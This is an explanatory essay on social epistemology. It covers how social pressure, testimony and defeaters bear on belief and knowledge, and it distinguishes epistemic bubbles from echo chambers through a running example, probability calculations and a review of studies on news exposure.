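# Echo chambers, epistemic bubbles and what social pressure does to belief and knowledge

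## Belief, justification, knowledge and social pressure

Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles are social structures that affect what their members hear and whom they believe. In an epistemic bubble, the group has left out relevant voices. In an echo chamber, members share beliefs that give them reasons to trust insiders far more than outsiders. Both are topics in social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people find out what is true with the help of others or in spite of them. Social epistemology also covers social pressure, which is the rewards and penalties people give one another for saying or believing something, including exclusion from the group. Philosophers ask how these structures and pressures affect a person's evidence, and whether someone who lives with them can still have reasonable beliefs and knowledge.

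Suppose Nora keeps the accounts at a firm that makes water filters. Everyone in her office holds that the new model removes lead from tap water. She has read a one-page summary of the laboratory tests and has heard the engineers say the filter works. She has also noticed that two colleagues asked to see the full results, and that nobody invites those two to lunch any more. Nora says the filter works. Whether she believes it, whether she should, and whether she knows it are separate questions.

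### Belief, confidence and withholding

To believe a claim is, roughly, to take it to be true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a belief also typically causes people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true, and they rely on it when reasoning about other matters. If Nora wants to avoid lead and believes that the filter works, she will drink the filtered water. She need not be thinking about the filter at the time. Most beliefs are standing beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them.

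Nora could also disbelieve the claim, which means believing it is false, or she could withhold belief. Withholding is more than having no opinion, because it involves taking a neutral attitude to the question. McGrath points out in *Being Neutral* that rocks neither believe nor disbelieve anything, but they are not neutral. Most philosophers also call this attitude "suspending judgement", though McGrath would reserve that phrase for putting off a judgement until some condition is met, as Nora might if she decided to make up her mind after reading the full results.

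Besides these attitudes, people have degrees of confidence, which philosophers often express as probabilities. Two of Nora's colleagues may both believe that the filter works, one with 80 per cent confidence and the other with 99. The distinction between belief and confidence matters because social pressure may give someone a reason to be less sure of a claim without giving her a reason to stop believing it.

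### Justification and knowledge

A belief is justified when the believer has evidence or other grounds that indicate it is true, or formed it in a way that tends to produce true beliefs. A justified belief can still be false, as when a careful reader believes a well-forged report, and a lucky guess is true without being justified.

Knowledge requires more than true belief, because a lucky guesser can believe something true without knowing it. Socrates compared the missing element to a tether that holds a true belief in place, and for a long time philosophers usually took it to be justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates this with a case from Alvin Goldman. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look real from the road.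 By chance he looks at one of the few real barns and thinks, "there's a barn". His belief is true and justified, yet he does not seem to know it, because he would have been fooled if he had looked almost anywhere else.

One popular diagnosis is that Henry lacks a crucial piece of evidence. If he learned that nearly everything barn-shaped in the town was a fake, he would no longer be justified in his belief. Unpossessed evidence is evidence that exists, or that someone could find, but that the believer does not have. On this diagnosis, it can prevent knowledge even when the believer is entirely reasonable. The theory needs a further restriction, because some unpossessed evidence is misleading. Suppose a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom's mother, a compulsive liar, tells someone else that the thief was Tom's twin. The witness would have doubted her eyes if she had heard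 this, but most people would still say she knows who took the book.

Some evidence that a person doesn't have may also count against the justification for their belief. In *Defeat*, Simion describes a doctor close to retirement who has stopped reading the journals and still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers. He has never come across the evidence that bacteria cause them. Simion judges his belief unjustified because the doctor could easily have had that evidence and, given his profession, should have had it. Similarly, if the full test results contain something damaging, it matters whether Nora should have asked to see them.

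### Other people's word

Nora has not tested the filter and would not know how to. Almost everyone is in the same position about almost everything. Rowley's *Social Epistemology* points out that without what others tell us, we would be nearly ignorant of history, science, current affairs and the inner lives of other people. An old tradition in philosophy nonetheless encourages us to see this dependence as a weakness. Descartes wanted each thinker to rely on his own reasoning, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, John Locke denied that other people's opinions "floating in one's brain" amounted to knowledge.

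The classic treatment of relying on experts is *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985). Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these but not all of them, and for some he lacks the training or talent even to follow the evidence. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Otherwise, he says, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence, and he finds that absurd.

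Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data to measure 47 events. One of five groups then spent about 60 more person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or in such cases the community knows it and no single member does.

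His claim that B's reasons are not evidence for what the expert says is harder to accept. Rowley appeals to the principle that if you have evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim, you already have some evidence for the claim. That fits ordinary practice better, since hearing that engineers tested the filter ought to make Nora more confident that it works. The difference matters little here, because on either account her reasons are only as good as the engineers' reasons.

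Philosophers also disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. Followers of David Hume think the listener needs independent grounds for thinking the speaker reliable, while followers of Thomas Reid think she may believe what she hears unless she has reason to doubt it. On both views, as Rowley describes them, she loses that entitlement if she has strong enough contrary evidence. Hardwig similarly thinks a layperson should usually defer to experts, but may refuse if, for example, an expert is lying or "knuckling under to social pressure" from others in the field. He adds that such charges matter more to outsiders like Nora than to fellow experts, because only the experts can test the argument for themselves.

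### Defeaters and evidence about evidence

A defeater is something that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man hears pattering at the back window, sees drops on the glass and believes that it is raining. His wife then tells him that the neighbour is spraying the house with a garden hose. The pattering no longer gives him good reason to believe that it is raining, and if he has no other evidence he should give up the belief, which is called full defeat. If she says it with the expression she wears when teasing him, he should only become less sure, which is partial defeat.

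Either way the defeater is prima facie, meaning that it counts unless something cancels it. If he remembers that the neighbour is abroad this week, this defeats the defeater, and his original justification returns. A defeater can either remove a reason to believe something or give a reason to believe the opposite. The story of the hose undercuts his belief, since it explains the drops without rain. If his wife has just walked in from the street with a dry coat, the coat rebuts the belief, because it is evidence that no rain is falling.

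The philosopher John Pollock gave the standard definition of a defeater as something that, when added to a reason for believing a claim, makes the two together no longer a reason to believe it. Simion objects that this leaves out partial defeat, where some of the support survives. Partial defeat is easier to describe with probabilities. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, so someone who starts at even odds (50 per cent) and receives evidence nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false ends at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

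Suppose an engineer's report moves Nora in this way. If she then learns that the engineer is careless, and that a favourable report was only twice as probable if the filter works as if it doesn't, her odds should fall to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. If she learns that he would have written the same report whatever the tests showed, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should return to 50 per cent.

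Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how good one's evidence or reasoning is. What Nora learns about the engineer is higher-order evidence, not evidence about lead or filters. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is a pilot called Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her calculation is correct, and the readings support her answer to a degree of 99 per cent. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning even though the sufferer feels clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

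Many philosophers think Aisha should now be much less confident about the fuel. Others reply that the state of her brain has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, and that the gauges still support the same conclusion. The first view requires her to set aside good evidence that she has in fact read correctly, while the second makes it hard to explain why flying on looks so reckless.

Nora is in a milder version of the same position. The laboratory summary is first-order evidence. From the empty seats at lunch, she can infer something about which findings her colleagues are likely to mention, but nothing about lead. Joshi, in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, argues that this kind of pressure is a partial, prima facie defeater.

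### Two ways a group moves a person

In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, and Nora's colleagues exert both on her. Informational influence is influence to accept what other people convey "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to other people's expectations, which brings approval, while failing to conform brings alienation. Nora is under informational influence when she reasons that the engineers know their trade and would have noticed a fault, and under normative influence when she thinks about where she will sit at lunch.

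To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard adapted an experiment by Solomon Asch in which people match the length of a line with one of three others after hearing the rest of the group give the same wrong answer. Their participants were 101 New York University students, and the group was wrong on 24 occasions. Students who answered aloud, face to face, made an average of 7.1 errors by following the group. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.9. A third set also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters told them that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and they averaged 12.5. Nearly half of this third set mentioned, without prompting, that they felt obliged to the others.

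The theatre tickets show how little it takes to create normative influence. The 5.9 errors behind the partitions are harder to interpret. Asch's control participants, who judged alone, averaged less than one error, so something still influenced the students when nobody could see them. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students treated the other answers as information, much as they might have deferred to a measuring instrument that contradicted their eyes. That is plausible, but many of the students had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so some of the errors may have come from a wish to fit in.

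The distinction matters because the two kinds of influence tend to affect belief differently. According to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion. Under normative influence, a person may say something she does not believe. Deutsch and Gerard add that the two commonly occur together. An experiment that counts spoken answers or button presses cannot show what a student believed about the lines.

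### Two senses of "knowing what you believe"

The phrase "knowing what you believe" has two senses, and social pressure threatens both kinds of knowledge. In one sense, Nora knows what she believes if her beliefs amount to knowledge, meaning that they are true, she has adequate grounds for them, and she is not right merely by luck. In the other sense, she knows what she believes if she can tell which beliefs she holds.

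An example in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) suggests how someone could fail in this second way. Some people sincerely affirm that the races are intellectually equal, yet often act and react as if they thought otherwise. Schwitzgebel argues that their judgement in the moment differs from their standing belief, and that they are best described as in between believing and not believing. Nora might be like this. She says in meetings that the filter works and feels sincere when she says it, but at home she buys bottled water for the baby.

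She can fail in either sense without failing in the other. She may be able to tell that she believes in the filter, even though her belief isn't knowledge because the full results would have changed her mind. Or the engineers' testimony may be as reliable as anyone could ask for, and she may still be unable to tell whether she believes them or has only got used to agreeing.

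## Telling an epistemic bubble from an echo chamber

Nora hears almost no criticism of the filter. Perhaps nobody who doubts it comes into the office, or perhaps her colleagues have learned to think badly of anyone who doubts it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) argues that these are different problems with different remedies, and that most writers have treated them as one.

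From 2001, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet let people choose sources with familiar views, at the expense of public forums where they might come across unfamiliar ones. In 2011 Eli Pariser added, in *The Filter Bubble*, that search engines and social networks were also choosing for people by personalising what each user saw. Both writers were mainly concerned with what people fail to hear. Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's *Echo Chamber* (2008), which covers the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and the audience for conservative media, instead describes how a broadcaster can teach listeners whom to distrust. Nguyen builds his account of echo chambers on their work and uses "epistemic bubble" for the problem that worried Sunstein and Pariser.

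### Voices left out

An epistemic bubble, in Nguyen's definition, is a social structure with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". The idea of coverage comes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A person's sources have coverage-reliability to the extent that they bring in all the relevant testimony from across the community. Nguyen imagines that all his friends are intelligent, trustworthy professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and avant-garde art, but might miss his country's slide into fascism. Although the professors tell him nothing false, his network is at fault because nobody in it follows politics.

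Coverage matters a great deal when people reason from silence, as Nora does when she thinks she would have heard if the filter had a fault. Suppose she starts out 50 per cent confident that the filter has no fault, and her sources would pass on news of a real fault nine times in ten and would never invent one. Hearing nothing is then ten times as probable if there is no fault as if there is one, so her confidence can rise to about 91 per cent. If her sources would pass on such news only one time in five, it should rise to only about 56 per cent.

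Bubbles can form without anyone intending it. People choose friends they like, and they tend to like people who resemble them, so a network of friends is a poor source of news. Other people can also narrow what someone hears, through censorship or the algorithms that personalise search results. Nguyen finds personalisation especially troubling because many users don't know it happens, and those who do can't see how it works well enough to correct for it. His term "epistemic bubble" is broader than Pariser's "filter bubble", which refers only to filtering by technology, so it can also apply to a neighbourhood of like-minded people.

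### Agreement that adds nothing

People in a bubble hear more agreement than they otherwise would, and this can mislead them even if all the information they receive is accurate. Agreement is often a good reason to become more confident, but not when the people who agree are copying one another or when the listener picked them because they agree. Nguyen calls the error of becoming more confident in these cases "bootstrapped corroboration."

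Suppose Nora starts at even odds on whether the filter works, and five friends tell her that it does. Each friend is three times as likely to say so if the filter works as if it doesn't. If the five judged independently, she should multiply her odds by 3 for each friend, which gives 243 to 1, or 99.6 per cent. If four of them are only repeating what the first one said, she should multiply by 3 once, which gives 75 per cent. Counting the four as extra witnesses would be like reading several copies of the same newspaper and becoming surer of the headline with each one, an example Nguyen takes from Wittgenstein.

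Agreement can be worthless as evidence even when people reached their views independently. Nguyen describes someone who believes in the Paleo diet and gathers a group of trusted advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached that view alone, but the believer chose them for it, so he would have heard the same agreement whether or not the diet works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and their agreement should not change his confidence in the diet.

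But Nora needn't ignore everyone who relies on someone else. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing have not analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons to trust the specialists who have. Nguyen accepts David Coady and Jennifer Lackey's point that such agreement still carries weight. Suppose Nora's other four friends each look into the first friend's record before repeating his claim, and would repeat it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. Each repetition then multiplies her odds by 1.5. If the four friends check separately, they raise her confidence from 75 per cent to about 94, still well short of 99.6.

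### Voices discredited

People in an echo chamber may hear outsiders perfectly well. Jamieson and Cappella define an echo chamber as an enclosed group that magnifies its own voices and insulates them from rebuttal. Nguyen adapts this definition to require a large disparity in trust between members and non-members. Members create the disparity by discrediting outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest and by inflating one another's credentials. To count as a member, a person must also share certain core beliefs, including some that support the disparity, such as that the mainstream press always lies. Philosophers dispute both this definition and how far it implies that members are to blame for what they believe.

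The membership condition excludes many groups that are merely close. Family members may trust one another far more than they trust strangers, but a daughter who comes to trust strangers still belongs to the family. A member of an echo chamber who starts to trust outsiders is on the way to losing membership.

In an echo chamber, trust in insiders and distrust of outsiders strengthen each other. Members believe insiders who say that outsiders are dishonest, and because they distrust outsiders, they discount anyone who could correct the insiders' mistakes. Nguyen thinks this explains how some public figures gain extraordinary trust. In a healthier community, regular contradiction limits how much anyone will believe a single person, but an echo chamber removes that limit.

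Nguyen reports that Jamieson and Cappella found several methods in Limbaugh's broadcasts. His constant attacks on the "mainstream media" discredited almost every source except himself and a few approved others. He used a private vocabulary that set his listeners apart. When he answered an opposing view, he also gave his listeners reasons to doubt the integrity of anyone who held it.

A community can be both an epistemic bubble and an echo chamber, to different degrees. Listeners who learn to distrust newspapers may stop reading them, which puts an echo chamber in a bubble too. But either can exist without the other. The professors of aesthetics are in a bubble even though they don't distrust political reporters, and a well-connected group with access to every newspaper can still believe only its own members. Echo chambers can also form outside politics. Nguyen believes he has seen them around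 diets, multi-level marketing, child-rearing, academic subdisciplines and CrossFit.

Nora's office does not yet meet these conditions for an echo chamber. Her colleagues have stopped inviting two people to lunch, but they may still consider both honest and competent. The penalty discourages people from speaking, which leaves gaps in what Nora hears, much as a bubble does. The office would become an echo chamber if the staff came to believe that anyone who asks for the full results must be working for a competitor, and stopped treating people who rejected that idea as colleagues worth hearing.

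### Warnings about what outsiders will say

Distrust protects a belief most effectively if it is in place before the contrary evidence arrives. *Evidential Preemption* (2021), by the philosopher Endre Begby, examines how speakers create this distrust in advance by warning an audience what their opponents will say. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) quotes one of Begby's examples. In 2015, the television commentator Bill O'Reilly told his audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, before giving his own explanation.

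To see how a warning can work, suppose a listener is 60 per cent confident in a claim and hears an outsider deny it. She thinks an outsider would deny it 95 per cent of the time if it were false and 20 per cent of the time if it were true. Multiplying her original odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.20/0.95 gives about 0.32 to 1, so her confidence should fall to 24 per cent.

Now suppose an insider has already persuaded her that outsiders are hostile or bribed and would deny the claim whether or not it was true. She expects a denial 95 per cent of the time either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the denial leaves her confidence at 60 per cent. She has listened to the outsider, understood him and applied the correct rule for updating her confidence. If she made a mistake, she made it earlier, when she accepted the insider's account of outsiders' motives.

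The denial can also raise her trust in the insider, because he predicted it. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident that he understands outsiders, and thinks his predictions about them would come true 90 per cent of the time if he does and 45 per cent if he doesn't. One successful prediction raises her confidence to 67 per cent and a second raises it to 80, so she will give more weight to what he tells her next. Nguyen calls arrangements like this disagreement-reinforcement mechanisms. He says that every plausible real example of an echo chamber he has come across has had one, though they are not part of his definition.

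However, the listener's figures overstate how much the denial supports the insider. Anyone who makes a controversial claim can predict that others will deny it, just as a swindler can predict that people will call him a swindler. If the denial was about as likely whether or not the insider had any special understanding, it should have added almost nothing to the listener's trust in him.

Nguyen's main real-world example is Pizzagate. Members of a right-wing forum on Reddit came to believe, falsely, that a pizza restaurant called Comet Ping Pong was the site of a child sex-trafficking ring run by a liberal conspiracy that involved Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. Edgar Welch, a member of the forum, forced his way into the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate. Once he was satisfied that there were no captive children, he surrendered to the police. Forum members already believed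 that the conspiracy controlled the mainstream media and staged events to discredit the right, so they concluded that Welch was a paid actor and took his report as further evidence of the conspiracy's power.

By denying the core belief, Welch lost the standing that would have made the others on the forum listen to him. An outsider might have expected his word to count for more than anyone's, because he had been an insider and had gone to look for himself.

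The forum's theory about the media also led its members to treat independent outsiders as copies of one another, which is the opposite mistake to bootstrapped corroboration. Suppose five newspapers separately investigate a rumour and deny it, and each denial is three times as probable if the rumour is false as if it is true. Someone who initially gives the rumour a 50 per cent chance of being true should lower that to 0.4 per cent. If he thinks all five newspapers took the story from a single source, he will lower it only to 25 per cent. If he thinks that source would have denied the rumour whether or not it was true, he will stay at 50 per cent.

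Philosophers disagree about whether a warning can give a listener a good reason to disregard what she hears later, or merely tends to make her disregard it. Begby thinks it can give her a good reason. He argues that if she is justified in taking a speaker's word, she is also justified in assuming that the speaker has weighed a large and representative sample of the evidence. When the speaker mentions what his opponents will say, she may suppose that he has already allowed for it. Begby adds that evidence should move people less when they were expecting it.

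Butzer replies that the listener learns of a disagreement from the warning itself and should respond to it straight away. If a passer-by says that it is two o'clock but that other people may say it is four, you have a reason to doubt him that you wouldn't have if he had only told you the time. In the earlier example, if the listener becomes sure that the outsider will deny the claim, and still thinks a denial much more likely if the claim is false, her confidence in the claim should fall from 60 to 24 per cent at once. Begby is right that the expected denial changes nothing when it comes, but only because she should already have taken it into account.

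Some warnings do seem to justify disregarding what others say, as when a professor of constitutional law tells you in advance what others will say about the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Butzer argues that you may disregard what people in a bar say about the case because the professor knows more than they do, so you could have disregarded them without her warning. Her warning gives you no reason to disregard an equally eminent professor who disagrees. Begby replies that a warning makes a difference when you have good reasons to trust one expert and know nothing about the other, since the first can tell you that the second is unreliable. Butzer answers that even then, learning that an apparently sincere person disagrees should lower your confidence a little.

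Butzer has the stronger argument about warnings that only mention disagreement, and he limits his case to those. Echo chambers depend more on warnings that also discredit the opponent. If a listener has good reason to believe that outsiders would deny a claim even if it were true, their denials are poor evidence against it. Whether she should discount their denials therefore depends on whether she has such a reason or only the word of insiders who have never had to defend what they say.

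### What happens when an outsider speaks

One way to tell the two structures apart is to look at how a member responds to an outsider. Someone in an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss what the outsider says, whereas someone in a bubble has none, so new facts may influence her as they would anyone else. Nguyen concludes that simple exposure to outside views can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, though how often exposure changes anyone's mind is an empirical question.

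The answer to the question can mislead in several ways. A person in a bubble may be hard to move because she is very confident. If Nora has wrongly counted five copies of one opinion as five separate opinions, her odds that it is right are 243 to 1. An outsider whose word favours the opposite view by 3 to 1 brings her down to 81 to 1, which is still nearly 99 per cent. She will look as stubborn as a cult member, even though she gave the outsider the right weight. The difference appears as more outsiders speak. After five independent ones, she should be back at even odds, while someone who thinks outsiders would say the same thing regardless of the truth will not have moved.

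People may also be unmoved by opposing arguments because they have already heard them. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, observes that politically committed people generally know the other side's standard arguments well but don't find them persuasive. And under normative influence, a member of a tight-knit group may scoff at an outsider in public but be privately troubled by what the outsider said.

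Echo chambers are hardest to tell apart from groups whose distrust is justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt, untrustworthy and out to undermine his true beliefs. On social or moral topics, Nguyen himself refuses to trust anyone who favours therapy to change people's sexual orientation. Everyone who relies on experts needs shortcuts like this. An observer might see a sound group and an echo chamber respond to a visitor in exactly the same way.

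According to Nguyen, the difference is in how the distrust arises. Members of an echo chamber discredit people for being outsiders, whatever the outsiders' record. One can therefore ask whether members would accept an outsider's report if it came from one of their own. It also helps to know whether they have ever come to trust an outsider who turned out to be right, and what happened to insiders who agreed with outsiders. These questions are easier to answer from outside the group than from within it, because a member will judge the outsiders' record using sources she already trusts.

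### How much of the other side people see

Social scientists have mostly studied what people read and watch, which is easier to record than trust. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) began with the browsing records of 1.2 million people in the United States who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their data. They kept the 50,383 who had read at least ten substantial news articles and two opinion pieces between March and May 2013. They scored each news site by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican in the latest presidential election. Among the twenty most popular sites, these scores ran from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. They then gave each reader the typical score of the sites they visited.

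Flaxman and colleagues measured how far apart readers were by taking the square root of the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly chosen people. The result was 0.11, the distance between ABC News and Fox News, which they considered moderate. For opinion pieces, it was 0.13 when readers went straight to a news site, 0.17 when they came through social media and 0.20 through a search engine. Yet people who used social media and search engines also saw somewhat more from the side they didn't favour. Readers who went directly to their favourite sites saw less variety, and direct visits accounted for 79 per cent of descriptive news reading.

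Individual reading habits were narrower than the overall figure suggests. About 78 per cent of these people got most of their news from a single publication. Flaxman and colleagues also excluded centrist sites and calculated how much of each person's remaining reading came from the side they favoured less. It was under 5 per cent for everyone except centrists. They concluded that "nearly all" users were in echo chambers. In Nguyen's terms they had found epistemic bubbles, because browsing records show what people opened, not whom they believed.

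Nelson and Webster (2015), in *Where Liberals and Conservatives Meet*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used a panel of about a million American adults run by the analytics company comScore to study the most visited political news sites in October 2014, just before the midterm elections. They counted two sites as connected if more people visited both than chance would predict from their audience sizes. Nearly every site had at least ten such connections, and the strongest were among the most popular sites, including Fox News's politics pages and those of the liberal Huffington Post. Nelson and Webster inferred that people choose political news more by popularity than by ideology, and said they hoped to dispel the "myth" of ideologically driven news consumption.

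The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If a hundred people each open the Huffington Post 99 times in a month and Fox News once, the two sites' audiences overlap completely, but only one visit in a hundred is to Fox News. Audience overlap is therefore a poor guide to the balance of any one person's reading. Nelson and Webster's later article, from 2017, partly addresses this problem. As Nguyen reports it, they found that liberals and conservatives visited the same sites and spent comparable amounts of time there.

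Using Facebook's own data, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, estimated that if people received shared news at random, about 45 per cent of what liberals saw and about 40 per cent of what conservatives saw would come from the other side. What their friends actually shared reduced this to 24 per cent for liberals and 35 per cent for conservatives. The ranking algorithm cut exposure to such stories by a further 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives, and users' own choices of what to click on cut it by another 6 and 17 per cent respectively. For liberals, at least, choice of friends mattered far more than the algorithm, which fits Nguyen's point about using friends as a news service better than Pariser's concern with personalisation.

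Later studies have found more separation in some places and less in others. *Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption* (Peterson, Goel and Iyengar) followed a national sample through the 2016 American presidential campaign. It found partisan isolation two to three times greater than earlier studies had, but still called it modest. The divide was wider for election news than for non-political news, so studies that mix the two may understate it. Mangold, Schoch and Stier argue in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (2024) that measurement problems and differences between countries had left the research inconclusive. They combined browsing histories with surveys in Europe and the United States, and separated political from other news. Ana Cardenal also combined surveys with web tracking, in Spain, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. She found no sign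 that people's choice of news outlets was putting them in echo chambers, according to Snurb's conference report *No Evidence of Echo Chambers from Selective Exposure* (2023).

Results also depend on the medium. *Growing Separation in the Television News Audience* (2020), which used the Nielsen Company's audience panel, confirmed that people did little to avoid opposing news online, but found that American television viewers became more loyal to their preferred news channels between 2016 and 2018. Someone whose browsing history looks balanced may spend every evening with one channel. Kitchens, Johnson and Gray studied more than four years of browsing by nearly 200,000 American adults and found that social media use had mixed effects on where people get their news. They measured the variety of a person's sources separately from the sources' political slant, because a person can add many sources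 that all lean the same way.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 129 studies and traced differences in their results to differences in measurement, region and platform. The first version of the review (2024), which covered 112 studies, found that those defining echo chambers by homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, and analysing large datasets computationally tended to confirm that echo chambers exist. Studies of the whole range of media that people use tended to reject the idea, but neither method measures distrust of outsiders.

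### What data would show an echo chamber

Nguyen anticipated this difficulty. He argues that studies of exposure bear only on epistemic bubbles, and that it is a mistake to conclude from them that echo chambers don't exist. He is right about that, because people can regularly read a newspaper they believe is lying, just to find out what it says. The University of Florida's *How Do Partisans Consume News on Social Media?* describes a study in which conservatives read a good deal from CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, while liberals kept to liberal sources. This was likely because conservatives had fewer outlets of their own and had to look elsewhere for variety, not because they were more tolerant.

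Nguyen cites Flaxman and colleagues as evidence against bubbles because they found that social media exposed people to more from the other side. But they also found that most readers still saw very little of it. Exposure is some evidence about echo chambers too. People usually avoid sources they consider malicious, so a group whose members choose to spend hours with outside media is somewhat less likely to be an echo chamber than one whose members never do.

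Nguyen's reply also means that exposure data cannot show that echo chambers exist, since their members may see a lot of outside media or hardly any. He needs evidence about trust instead, and he has much less of that. He relies mostly on Jamieson and Cappella, who argue that the beliefs of Limbaugh's listeners survived frequent contact with opposing views. Their book was ten years old when he wrote, and it concerns one part of the media in one country. A belief may also survive contradiction because the person who holds it is right, as the anti-Nazi example shows.

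Polarised opinions are not enough to identify an echo chamber either. Baumgaertner and Justwan (2022), in *The preference for belief, issue polarization, and echo chambers*, built a network model in which people prefer having a belief to staying neutral. That preference can divide a community into opposing camps with little or no exclusion. A researcher who found two opposing camps could not tell from their opinions alone whether members had stopped hearing one another, stopped trusting one another, or done neither. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) accordingly treats the prevalence of echo chambers as a separate question from the prevalence of bubbles.

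To find an echo chamber, researchers would have to measure trust directly. They could ask members how much they trust particular insiders and outsiders on questions with checkable answers, and compare those ratings with how often each source is right. A large gap in trust without a matching gap in accuracy would help distinguish an echo chamber from a group with good reasons for its distrust.

An experiment could test whether members respond to the evidence or to the person who presents it. Researchers might give everyone the same report, attributing it at random to an insider or an equally qualified outsider. Members of a bubble should respond similarly to both, while members of an echo chamber should give the report little weight when it is attributed to an outsider. The researchers could also warn some members beforehand that outsiders would make such claims, and ask everyone afterwards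 how much they trusted the person who gave the warning. If contrary reports increased that trust, the researchers would have observed a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism.

They would still need to check the membership condition by tracking what happens to insiders who publicly say that some outsiders deserve to be believed. In Nora's office, they would find out whether the engineers still ask the two missing colleagues for advice about lead.

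## Judging whether members of an echo chamber believe reasonably

The members of an echo chamber may have reasoned badly, or they may have reasoned well from what others taught them, so correctly identifying an echo chamber doesn't settle how to judge them. Philosophers disagree about how much of the fault lies with the members and how much with the structure of the echo chamber.

### The teenager and the conspiracy theorist

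Nguyen imagines a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber. His parents, relatives and family friends all belong to it, and they taught him at home or sent him to a school that shared their beliefs. Nguyen thinks a child does nothing wrong by trusting the adults around him. But by the time the teenager meets outsiders, he already believes that they are malicious. He investigates with energy and confidence, looking for new sources, checking the credentials of supposed experts and rejecting those who fail his tests. Because he learned the tests from his family, investigating only makes him surer of what he already believed. When outsiders contradict him, as his parents predicted, he trusts his parents more.

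Nguyen compares the teenager with Oliver, a fictional character whom Quassim Cassam discusses in *Vice Epistemology* (2016). Oliver believes that the collapse of the twin towers on 11 September 2001 was an inside job, and he can cite many conspiracy websites in support. Cassam attributes this belief to Oliver's intellectual character, which he calls "gullible, cynical, and prejudiced", since Oliver is gullible about the websites and cynical about the mainstream media. Cassam allows that Oliver may not be to blame for these vices, which he may have picked up as a child, but still attributes the belief to them. Nguyen accepts that vices can produce beliefs like Oliver's. He objects that the teenager could reach the same beliefs through good habits, in which case much of the responsibility lies with the community that misled him.

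Nguyen still thinks people in an epistemic bubble are usually at fault if they could easily have looked elsewhere, and so are adults who give up good sources for the comfort of belonging. In *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs*, Dana Bouwknegt objects that the teenager's circumstances are too specific to explain much about the probably larger group of people who join an echo chamber later in life. To account for some of them, Nguyen resorts to vices such as conformity, the kind of explanation he wanted to avoid.

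*What's so bad about echo chambers?* (Ranalli and Malcolm, 2023) discusses a real person like the teenager, Guinevere Turner, who grew up in a closed commune called the Lyman Family. Its leader, Mel Lyman, told the children that a UFO would take them to Venus on 5 January 1974, and they sat up all night listening for it. Everyone Turner had reason to trust believed him, and she had no access to anyone who would have told her otherwise. Ranalli and Malcolm find it hard to call her belief irrational.

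The teenager is harder to defend than Turner because he has heard the other side. Nguyen himself points out that the teenager violates the philosopher Thomas Kelly's principle that the order in which people acquire evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. If the teenager had met outsiders first, he would probably have found the echo chamber's view of them suspicious.

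Suppose a teenager's parents tell him that outsiders are dishonest. Their word favours that claim by 9 to 1, and the outsiders' record of telling the truth counts against it by 9 to 1. Anyone who starts at even odds and weighs both should finish at even odds, whichever came first. The teenager hears his parents first and becomes 90 per cent confident that outsiders are dishonest. If he then treats the matter as settled and gives the outsiders' record no weight, he stays at 90 per cent. Someone who learned of the outsiders' record first and made the same mistake would stay at 10 per cent.

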